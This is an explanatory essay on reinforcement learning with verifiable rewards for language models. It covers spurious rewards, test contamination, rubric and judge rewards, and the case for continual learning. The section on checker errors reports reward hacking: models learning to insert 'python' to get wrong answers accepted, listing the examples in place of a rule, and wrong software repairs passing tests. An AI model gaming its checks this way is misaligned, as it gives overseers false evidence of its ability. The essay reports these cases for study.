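If the training mainly brings out what is already in the model, the reward might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model built for mathematics, with GRPO and several bad rewards. One gave each attempt a 1 or a 0 at random, another rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer, and a third rewarded any attempt that put its answer in the expected kind of box, whether or not the answer was right.

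The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised this by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4, and the format reward by 13.8. On this benchmark, random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

Much of the gain came from the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on those without. With most of the bad rewards, the share of answers with code quickly rose to around 90%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training, raised the model's score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points because Llama didn't already have the habit.

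Under the plain policy gradient, random rewards shouldn't favour any habit, because a coin toss gives good and bad attempts positive advantages equally often and the updates cancel out over many groups. But GRPO's clip function removes part of an update once a token's probability has moved too far, and the remaining updates no longer average to zero. Shao and colleagues argue that this leftover push favours whatever the model was already inclined to write. When they switched off the clipping, or made only one update per round so that it never applied, 650 steps of training did not reproduce the steady rise. Some of those runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

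The Qwen models gained from most of the bad rewards, while Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability. This matters because much of the published research on outcome-based training uses Qwen models.

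The reward does have an effect, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that it does nothing. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. When the researchers rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping, but correct rewards still raised the score. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did best, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

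By 2026, researchers were using random rewards to measure how much dormant ability a model has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens in place of questions, with rewards again decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens followed an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Evidently, an instruction can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then happen to strengthen. The same contrast appeared in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so dormant ability isn't limited to Qwen, although Qwen models seem to have more of it that is easy to bring out.

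### Had the models seen the tests?

Another explanation for Qwen's strange results is contamination, the presence of test questions in the pretraining data. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by showing models only the first 80% of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but none of the AIME 2025 questions. A small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none from AIME 2025.

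AIME questions are also much harder than those in MATH, and the Llama model was weaker, so difficulty and general ability explain some of these gaps. Still, a model that can answer more than half of a set of truncated questions has probably been trained on many of them. On a set of factual questions outside mathematics, the Qwen models were not consistently better at completing the missing text, so they were not simply better at guessing how a question ends.

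To avoid the problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated random calculations that no model could have seen and repeated the experiment with bad rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B now improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made its training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made its performance collapse. With correct rewards, it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but a Llama model given the same rewards did not.

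*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by contrast, checked its training problems against the list of sources that Qwen's developers had published, found no overlap, and concluded that its training data was not contaminated. This finding and the previous one can both be right, because this one is about the problems used for reinforcement learning and the previous one is about the problems used for testing. The developers' list may also be incomplete.

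Contamination does not clearly favour either side. If a model has memorised an answer but rarely produces it, reinforcement learning can make it produce that answer more often, and the higher score will look like better reasoning. But the memorised answer also turns up among the base model's 256 attempts, which makes the base model look more capable than it is. Memorised answers probably account for some of the Qwen base model's 96.2% on MATH-500 in the table above. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the results on Yue and colleagues' programming problems, which date from August 2024 to January 2025, and the base model caught up with the trained model on those too.

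*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model got wrong before the training and right after it. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all 29. This result proves less than it seems to, because a problem counted as wrong whenever the model's single most probable answer was wrong. With one random attempt, the untrained model already solved these problems about 24% of the time, so they were never far out of its reach. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning in the study, on top of a much larger improvement from better formatting.

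### Which comparisons to trust

Tu and colleagues set conditions for trusting a study's gains. The study should give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and report the whole curve as $k$ rises. It should also repeat the run with at least three random seeds, use at least one test set that shows no sign of contamination, and record how often each model declines to answer.

A model can score higher by guessing where it used to say that it didn't know. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%, so not all of its gain came from extra guessing. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model left 1,136 questions unanswered and a comparable model trained by reinforcement learning left 103, but the second model was less accurate on the questions both attempted,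 at 10.0% against 12.5%.

They also reran published models under one set of conditions, averaging 32 single attempts at each question. One model's AIME 2024 score fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and another's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. Other models' scores barely changed. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Tu and colleagues say that changing the random seed or the sampling settings alone can shift a score by 3 to 5 points. A gap of a few points between two models on AIME is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

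Yue and colleagues met the most important of these standards by giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting the curves. Their study is weaker in that it used older mathematics tests with Qwen models, and its own training run was small. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 is too large to be noise, but it was measured on single attempts, so it doesn't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems in 256 attempts. The pass@k experiments don't settle this for R1-Zero either, because it has about 20 times as many weights as the largest model tested in them.

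### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base version could do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, say that it does. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for longer than usual and report that it found strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". According to Tu and colleagues, the *ProRL* training limited how far the model could drift and periodically reset that limit, and the gains were largest where the base model had struggled.

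Tu and colleagues reran the model on six sets of mathematics problems and got an average of 60.2%, against a reported 60.1%, although scores on individual sets differed from the reported ones by up to 9 points in either direction. This confirms the model's overall performance, but not the claim about what its base model could never do. That claim depends on which problems the base model was given and how many attempts it got.

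More training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in Yue and colleagues' run but widened it in *ProRL*. The periodic limit on drift probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Yue and colleagues found that adding a similar penalty lowered the score at 128 attempts. The number and variety of training problems is a more plausible explanation, because their model had practised so much on the same 2,000.

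At least some of the narrowing comes from a particular update rule, which researchers can change. Tu and colleagues describe work that found that GRPO tends to reinforce attempts the model was already likely to make. Giving extra reward to unlikely successes, together with more training, improved a theorem prover's results when it had many attempts. Plyusov and colleagues similarly found that weakening the updates from groups of mostly successful attempts raises pass@256.

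### Combining skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Suppose it can reverse a word and can double each letter, but has never done one after the other. If reward teaches it to do so, it has learned something that was not in its training text, although the text did contain the separate skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises the result as showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

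*Select and Improve* got a different result from a similar test. The problems were chains of small calculations, each needing the result of the one before. They used arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The researchers first trained models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. When the examples included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer ones and scores rose substantially. Scores did not rise when the examples included only single calculations, even though the models could do each calculation.

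Other experiments fall between these two. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded models for two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed to combine them. Their scores stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a strategy they had not practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined problems also improved the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills might not be enough for the combined problems.

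Differences in what was rewarded may help reconcile these results. The *OMEGA* models were never rewarded for combining two skills, so their training did not particularly encourage it. The *Select and Improve* models trained on chains, but if a model never completes a chain, every attempt scores zero and the update is zero too. A few two-part examples may have been enough to produce the first successes. This explanation implies that the model in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues sometimes combined its skills correctly before training. The results would then differ because the models started with different abilities, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

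Chains of steps also show why sharpening is hard to separate from new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 1,250 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 18%. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will complete the chain in about 36% of attempts. Training has only sharpened each step, but the model now regularly solves a problem it would usually have missed in 256 attempts. With 50 steps, the base model would succeed less than once in 50 million attempts, and the trained model about once in 13. For long tasks, it would therefore be a weak criticism to say that reward "only" makes a model more reliable.

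### What a verifier can find without help

Some of this can be proved in a simplified setting. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, considers a learner that submits whole answers to a checker and learns only whether each is right. After $n$ checks, it can succeed only if the right answer was among those $n$ or is its final guess. Its chance of success is therefore at most the total probability it initially gave to its $n+1$ most likely answers. A learner with no idea which of 1,024 answers is right may need 1,023 checks to be certain.

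This is the argument for sharpening in its simplest form, because a verifier alone can only confirm what the prior already proposes. But the theorem also covers a learner that first solves easier, related problems, which may let it rule out many answers at once. If those problems cut the 1,024 possibilities to 16, the learner needs at most 15 checks. Yueksel proves that each ideally chosen bit of information from such problems halves the number of checks.

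The theorem assumes a learner that makes perfect use of the information it receives, which real models don't. Given a fixed amount of training on artificial problems, a small neural network used all of the available information when the hidden quantity had 5 bits and none when it had 11. The proof shows that practice on related problems can take a learner beyond its prior, but the experiment shows that it may not. The difference between *ProRL* and the run by Yue and colleagues could be an example of this.

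### Patel and Sutton on the prior

Patel claimed that imitation helps because it gives a model successes that reward can then build on. The evidence strongly supports him. Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen model in Yue and colleagues' run solved 9.9% of its training problems on the first attempt and two-thirds of them within 256 attempts. Without what it had learned by imitation, there would have been nothing to reward. Yue and colleagues add that Go and Atari are poor precedents for starting from nothing, because a language model chooses among far more possible sequences than a game-playing agent, and random ones are almost all nonsense.

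But they also call the prior a double-edged sword, for a reason close to Sutton's worry. Since nearly everything that departs from the prior is nonsense, the model is rewarded almost only for attempts that resemble what it would have written anyway, and training makes those still more likely. The coin-toss experiments show how strong this pull can be, since the model's habit of writing Python code grew even when the reward did not depend on it.

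Yue and colleagues found that a particular kind of training explores too little. This is a narrower problem than the one Sutton described, which was that researchers get locked in to human knowledge. Weaker updates for common successes, longer training and better-chosen problems all seem to help, and none requires giving up the prior.

Supporting Sutton's claim that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly would require a system that learned without human data and did better, as AlphaZero did. No experiment here includes one. The nearest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1, but both started from the same model pretrained on human text. His argument remains a prediction about methods that nobody has yet built for language.

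Even a good prior can hurt on some problems. A prior helps only if it makes the right answer likelier than a blind guess would. A blind guess on an AIME problem is right one time in a thousand, and a model that is confidently wrong may do worse. The Qwen model never solved a third of its training problems in 256 attempts, and these probably include some where what it had learned from people pointed it away from the answer.

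AlphaProof may be the best counterexample to the idea that such a model stays stuck. It went far beyond the human proofs it started from, partly by practising on variations of problems it could not yet solve, much the same remedy as in Yueksel's theorem. It could do this because Lean can check a proof of any variation without a person supplying the answer.

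## Which tasks can be checked automatically, and what happens with the rest

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker that let AlphaProof practise on problems it made up. Medical advice or a plan for a new shop can be good or bad, but no simple program can score it, and R1-Zero's training needed about five million scores. How far outcome-based training can go therefore depends on how many kinds of work people can make checkable, and on whether practice on those makes a model better at the rest.

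### What makes a task easy to check

In his influential *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. It is easy to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years.

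People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once someone has solved a competition problem, a program can mark any number of attempts at it. Similarly, a thorough set of tests lets a program check any number of attempts at a programming task, which people would otherwise have to check by reading the code.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, scores closely match the quality of the solutions, and scores rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

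Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. His stronger argument is that quick, accurate scores allow many training updates, each based on a lot of information.

### Checkable and grounded are different properties

A task can be easy to check without having a grounded reward, or have a grounded reward and be hard to check. Applying Silver and Sutton's definition to six kinds of task gives roughly this result.

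| Task | What scores an attempt | Time per score | Is the reward grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds | Yes, within the rules of the formal system |
| Problem with a numerical answer | A comparison with a stored answer | Almost none | Debatable, because a person usually supplied the answer |
| Computer program | Unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs | Seconds or minutes | Partly, because the program really runs but people choose the tests |
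| Medical advice | An AI judge with a checklist | Seconds | No, because nobody has followed the advice |
| New material | A laboratory measurement | Hours or days | Yes |
| Business plan | The profits of the business | Years | Yes |

Medical advice could have a grounded reward too. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could report how much their headache still hurts, so that an assistant could recommend better medication. Grading the advice against a checklist is quicker, but the reward is then an opinion of the advice instead of a report of its effect.

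Rewards based on a stored answer are the hardest to classify as grounded or not. Silver and Sutton count exam results as a grounded reward for an AI language tutor, even though many exams are marked against an answer key. The tutor's reward is grounded because the pupil's mark is a consequence of the teaching. When a model takes the exam itself, the only consequence of its answer is the comparison with the key. If the key is wrong, the model loses marks for a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifiers, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a common programming test, are wrong.

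An answer key also exists only for problems that someone has already solved. *Rethinking verifiability*, an essay on the different forms that checking can take, separates these problems from tasks that anyone can check directly, such as a programming task with its own tests. This difference matters for discovery, because a direct check can work even when nobody knows the best answer. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one, a problem suited to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests candidate solutions. A program can check that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one. Wei adds that it does not matter if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere, since people want the solution to this one problem.

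### Checklists as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried to extend outcome-based training to medicine and to science questions without simple answers. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field, and for each question a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 points that a good answer should meet. It labelled each point as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, a judge model decides whether an attempt meets each point, and the reward is

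$$r=\frac{w_1c_1+\dots+w_kc_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets point $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential point, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important point and 0.3 for an optional one. If the only point is that the answer matches the key, this is the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

Suppose the question is about chest pain and the rubric has one point of each kind. An answer that omits the essential advice to call an ambulance but meets the other three points scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses only the point rated important scores 0.76. The safer answer correctly gets the higher reward, but the dangerous one still gets about two-thirds of the maximum.

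Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO, with 16 attempts at each question. They tested its medical answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. The best version of the training gave the judge the whole checklist and had it choose a single mark out of ten. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher than one trained with a judge that had no checklist. A fixed list of general points, such as being concise, did worse than a checklist written for each question.

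In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no checklist | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

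Imitation did worst. Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by people, provided the model had a reference answer to work from.

In the main comparison, the same small OpenAI model judged both the training attempts and the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The result on GPQA Diamond is more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. The model trained with rubrics scored 7% higher on it than the model trained with a judge that had no rubric.

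By Silver and Sutton's standard, these rewards are still human prejudgement, even though a machine applies them. The test has the same limit because it also scores answers against what physicians thought a good answer should contain. If a model found better advice than physicians expected, neither the reward nor the test would show it.

### How good the judge has to be

More accurate judges usually cost more. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to test whether the extra accuracy is worth the cost. They used HealthBench for medicine and PRBench, a set of professional tasks with rubrics, for law and finance. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using a different judge for each run. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models and also served as the standard for measuring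 each judge's accuracy.

A judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how well the model it trained would do. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement with the three reference models by F1, a score between 0 and 1. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, and the 8-billion-weight Qwen model both scored about 0.76 as judges on the hard medical questions. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, while training with Qwen as the judge left the model below its starting score. In the Qwen run, a copy of Qwen was in effect judging its own answers. Very low accuracy was still harmful, as a judge with an F1 of 0.54 gave poor results and left the smallest model well below its starting score.

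Grading a thousand medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma, or about $12,800 and $43 for a run of 96,000 attempts. Averaged over the three fields, training with Gemma came within 0.01 of the best judge's result and achieved 95% of the available improvement. An even cheaper option achieved 82% on average, but only 46% on one of the medical tests.

The title claims more than the experiment can show. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the training results, so another team would not have known in advance to pick it. They never used the three expensive reference models as judges in training, because the grading would have cost too much. The legal and financial training sets had only 225 and 269 tasks. The final scores are also other AI models' judgments, although two people who checked 50 of Opus's medical verdicts found no errors. Cheap judges did about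 as well as costlier ones in this comparison, but nobody knows whether any of them was good enough for patients or clients.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The review by Gupta and Joshi helps explain how two judges with the same accuracy can have such different effects. Like Arunkumar and colleagues, they conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

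$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO learns from this difference. If 40% of scores are wrong at random, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2 and the average update still points in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though its trainers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that training will work.

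In practice, many checker errors are rejections of right answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. For example, a checker may not treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. To estimate how often this happened during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers, then adjusted the training update to compensate. This brought the results close to those of training without checker errors.

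Checker errors can ruin training when the model learns to cause them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a flawed checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a correct checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because the gain was too small.

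These errors also occur in checkers that people regard as exact. In one logic benchmark, the model sees labeled examples and has to write a rule that explains them. The checker is a deterministic program that correctly tests whether the model's output gives each example the right label, but it doesn't test whether the output is a general rule. Models trained with this reward learned to list the examples and their labels instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. From about step 250 of a training run, the reward kept rising while the model's real performance stalled.

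Even Lean can fail in this way, because it checks that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If someone accidentally asks for a proof about every number that is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. An audit of five sets of formal problems reported 4,833 faults, including empty statements like this one and statements that cannot be proved, although the auditors had mechanically proved only 398 of the faults.

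Unit tests tend to accept wrong solutions. In 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. An audit before training may underestimate the problem, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

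### Rewards from experiments

A laboratory measurement is the clearest example of a grounded reward, because it shows what happened when someone tried the idea. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces automated experiments back two decades to the Robot Scientist, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. A later robot searched combinations of ten variables for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive chemical reactions. These systems learned from the consequences of their actions, but they used the results to interpret hypotheses or guide a search rather than to adjust a language model's weights after each measurement. Published results for that kind of training seem scarce.

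Training on physical experiments can take too long. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been a one-day chemical synthesis, 100 robot laboratories, each running one synthesis at a time without pause, would have needed 145 years.

Someone also has to interpret each measurement. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether they had identified the products correctly. A reward based on those identifications would have trained a model on any errors in them. Language models don't necessarily solve this, since GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones in ChemCrow, another chemistry system.

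Developers could use simulators to save time. Silver and Sutton accept this to some extent, since one of their examples of a grounded reward is a material's tensile strength measured in a simulator. Sutton took a stricter view in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He said that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world, and that a simulator cannot show how a robot's motors will wear or what investors are thinking. Running code in a copy of a software project could easily count as grounded experience by the looser standard, but hardly any current training environment would meet the stricter one.

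### Whether practice on checkable tasks helps with other work

If most valuable work is hard to check, outcome-based training needs its gains to carry over from mathematics and code. Ord predicts in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that they mostly won't, and Sutskever's comparison of two programming students makes a similar point. Patel suggested to Sutskever that companies could either add more kinds of practice, so that a model that wins programming contests also learns to build good applications, or look for a way for a model to use what it learned in one environment to do better in another. Sutskever considers weak generalisation the fundamental problem, so he would presumably see more practice environments as a way around it. He said the student who does well after 100 hours has "it", but could not say much about what "it" is.

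DeepSeek-R1 fits his comparison quite well, because it improved where its training rewarded it. It became far better at programming contests but not clearly better at software engineering, so practice on contests did not make up for the lack of practice on larger programs. Its score for open-ended answers rose sharply when DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness. R1-Zero, trained only on checkable rewards, did much worse on open-ended questions, but it had also skipped the usual training for conversation, so this doesn't show that practice on mathematics was useless for them.

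Other evidence suggests that some ability does carry over. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that combined checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, which worked better than either reward alone. If practice on checkable problems had taught the model everything it needed for open-ended questions, the rubrics should have added nothing. But the size of the effect depends on which tests the researchers used, and the combination would also do better if each kind of practice helped only with its own kind of question.

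Training in one field can also harm performance in another. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with an error-prone checker and did not correct for its errors, the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. All fields share one set of weights, so a change made for mathematics affects the others, not necessarily for the better.

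The most advanced systems have been checked more thoroughly in formal mathematics than in open-ended research. Two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with Lean checking their proofs. Ding and colleagues reviewed systems that do research largely by themselves, mostly in AI and machine learning, and examined 24 working ones in detail. Twenty of them had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that their findings were new. Nine systems ran a full cycle of research and feedback. Seven of these got their feedback from mechanical re-runs, and the developers of an eighth claimed success without an outside check. The ninth, the only one with outside validation, dated from before language-model agents.

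These figures measure how well other people can check the research. Some of the unchecked findings may be good, so the figures cannot show that the systems are worse at research than at mathematics. The figures also show that developers have little to reward in open-ended research, because a training run would need a reliable score for each finding.

Tom Cunningham predicted in *LLM verification* (2025) that AI models will increasingly supply such scores. He expects documents to come with a checklist in which several models assess whether the facts are accurate, the argument is consistent and the central idea is new. Mathematicians and programmers already check AI-written work with Lean and unit tests, and he expects this to spread to other knowledge work. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much independent evidence as two, because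 they tend to make the same mistakes.

Nobody outside the leading companies can tell how much of their models' skill at open-ended work comes from practice on checkable tasks. Sutskever says he hears that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to training. If a new model writes better legal advice, its mathematics training may have helped, or the company may have trained it on legal tasks with rubrics. Only a published comparison of the same model trained with and without the legal tasks could show how much each contributed.

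### Who designs the tasks

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of his company, Oak Lab, thinks this dependence on human design is the main obstacle. AI companies generate synthetic data to train models when human text runs short. Javed told Sequoia Capital that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and for now people do. He asked who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation.

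His example was a drone that flies by echolocation. A company could generate synthetic data for 50 universes, but in his view the drone would learn to fly this way only if experts had first worked out what the right data looked like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for the experts. The interviewer replied that the newest self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt to real roads. Javed answered that many engineers must have built those simulators, found where they differed unacceptably from real driving and corrected them. He accepts that simulators are useful, but wants the agent to learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction fails.

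The same objection applies to the environments for outcome-based training. People choose the mathematics problems, write or select the unit tests, and decide which questions need rubrics. In the logic benchmark, a human design decision caused the error in the reward, and the training process could not detect it.

The usual reply is that models now help with this work. Gemini, for example, prepared AlphaProof's practice problems. Ding and colleagues describe a system in which a language model invents mathematical conjectures and tries to prove them, and another, Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward code for a learning agent. Eureka keeps code only if training with it measurably improves the agent. In medicine, model-written rubrics worked about as well as human ones.

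This reply is strongest where something other than a model's opinion can reveal a bad task. Lean rejects a false proof no matter who wrote the problem, and Eureka can measure whether its agent improves. Elsewhere the results are worse. When researchers had a language model write new tests to close loopholes in software benchmarks, 61.9% of the tests rejected the known correct repair. When the model that wrote the medical rubrics had no reference answers, the rubrics' score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, and they lost most of their advantage over a simpler method.

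Javed's vacation test therefore gives different results in different fields. With its engineers away, a system like AlphaProof could keep making up variations of problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. A medical system could also keep writing rubrics and training on them, but only from the reference answers it already had. If a treatment in those answers turned out to be harmful, the system would keep rewarding models for recommending it until someone changed the answers.

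## Whether learning that stops after training counts

Javed's question about engineers on vacation concerns who prepares the training. He and Sutton also object that the training ends, which would be a problem even if the training were perfect. A released model talks to millions of people, and none of those conversations changes it. In 2026, an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton why today's assistants are not learners, since they remember things about her and adapt during a conversation. He answered, "Their weights never change." He added that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning was continual.

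Patel connects this to the bitter lesson. Most of the computing used for a language model goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing during that time. On Sutton's view, a method that learns nothing from most of its computing does not make good use of scale.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026 to build agents that keep learning while they work. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they left John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, they want an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible for a trillion-weight model with today's memory chips, but could be possible in five to ten years. Their argument against frozen models therefore also supports their company,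 which has not yet shown that its alternative works at that scale.

### The big world hypothesis

The argument starts from the claim that no agent can hold a complete model of the world, because the world contains many other agents, each about as complex as the learner. Javed gives the example of the two largest AI systems in the world, neither of which could fully model the other. In an earlier talk, summarised by the Alberta research institute Amii (2023), he made the more exact claim that for many problems the agent could not represent the best policy or value function even with unlimited data.

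An agent therefore has to approximate, and it does best to be accurate about the part of the world it is in, at the expense of the rest. But nobody knows in advance which part that will be. Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning how their colleagues and clients differ from average people, which no one could have taught them beforehand. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) adds that designers can't anticipate how an agent's own design might need to change. So the agent must keep learning after its release, and Sutton and Javed conclude that its weights must keep changing.

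Most of this is convincing. No training run could include the habits of a client who signs up next year. The claim about capacity is less secure, because an agent rarely needs a complete model of anyone. Knowing that a colleague likes short emails takes very little capacity. The last step is the weakest, because the argument shows that an agent must take in new information after its release, but not that it must store the information in its weights.

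A formal version of the hypothesis does not close this gap. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat an agent as a small computation running inside a larger one that can run any program. The agent is always smaller than its environment, however much capacity it has. They then propose a goal for it, which they call interactivity:

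$$\mathbb{I}=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

$K(\text{future})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and $K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$ is the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent scores highly if its behaviour is complicated but its past makes that behaviour predictable. In general no program can compute $K$, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead:

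$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}\approx\sum_k\Big[\delta_k^2(\theta_{\text{frozen}})-\delta_k^2(\theta_{\text{learning}})\Big]$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the temporal-difference error at step $k$, computed for predictions of the agent's own observations and actions. The first term uses weights frozen at their current values, and the second uses weights that keep updating. If the squared errors over the next ten steps add up to 5 with frozen weights and 2 with updating weights, the agent's interactivity is 3.

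Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an agent with this goal stops learning, it does worse than it could have. This follows almost directly from the choice of goal, because once the weights stop changing, the two terms are identical and the score is zero. An agent whose goal is to repair software might lose nothing if its weights stopped changing, provided it could already handle the software it meets. Lewandowski and colleagues say their thesis, that interactivity measures an agent's capacity to keep adapting, is speculative.

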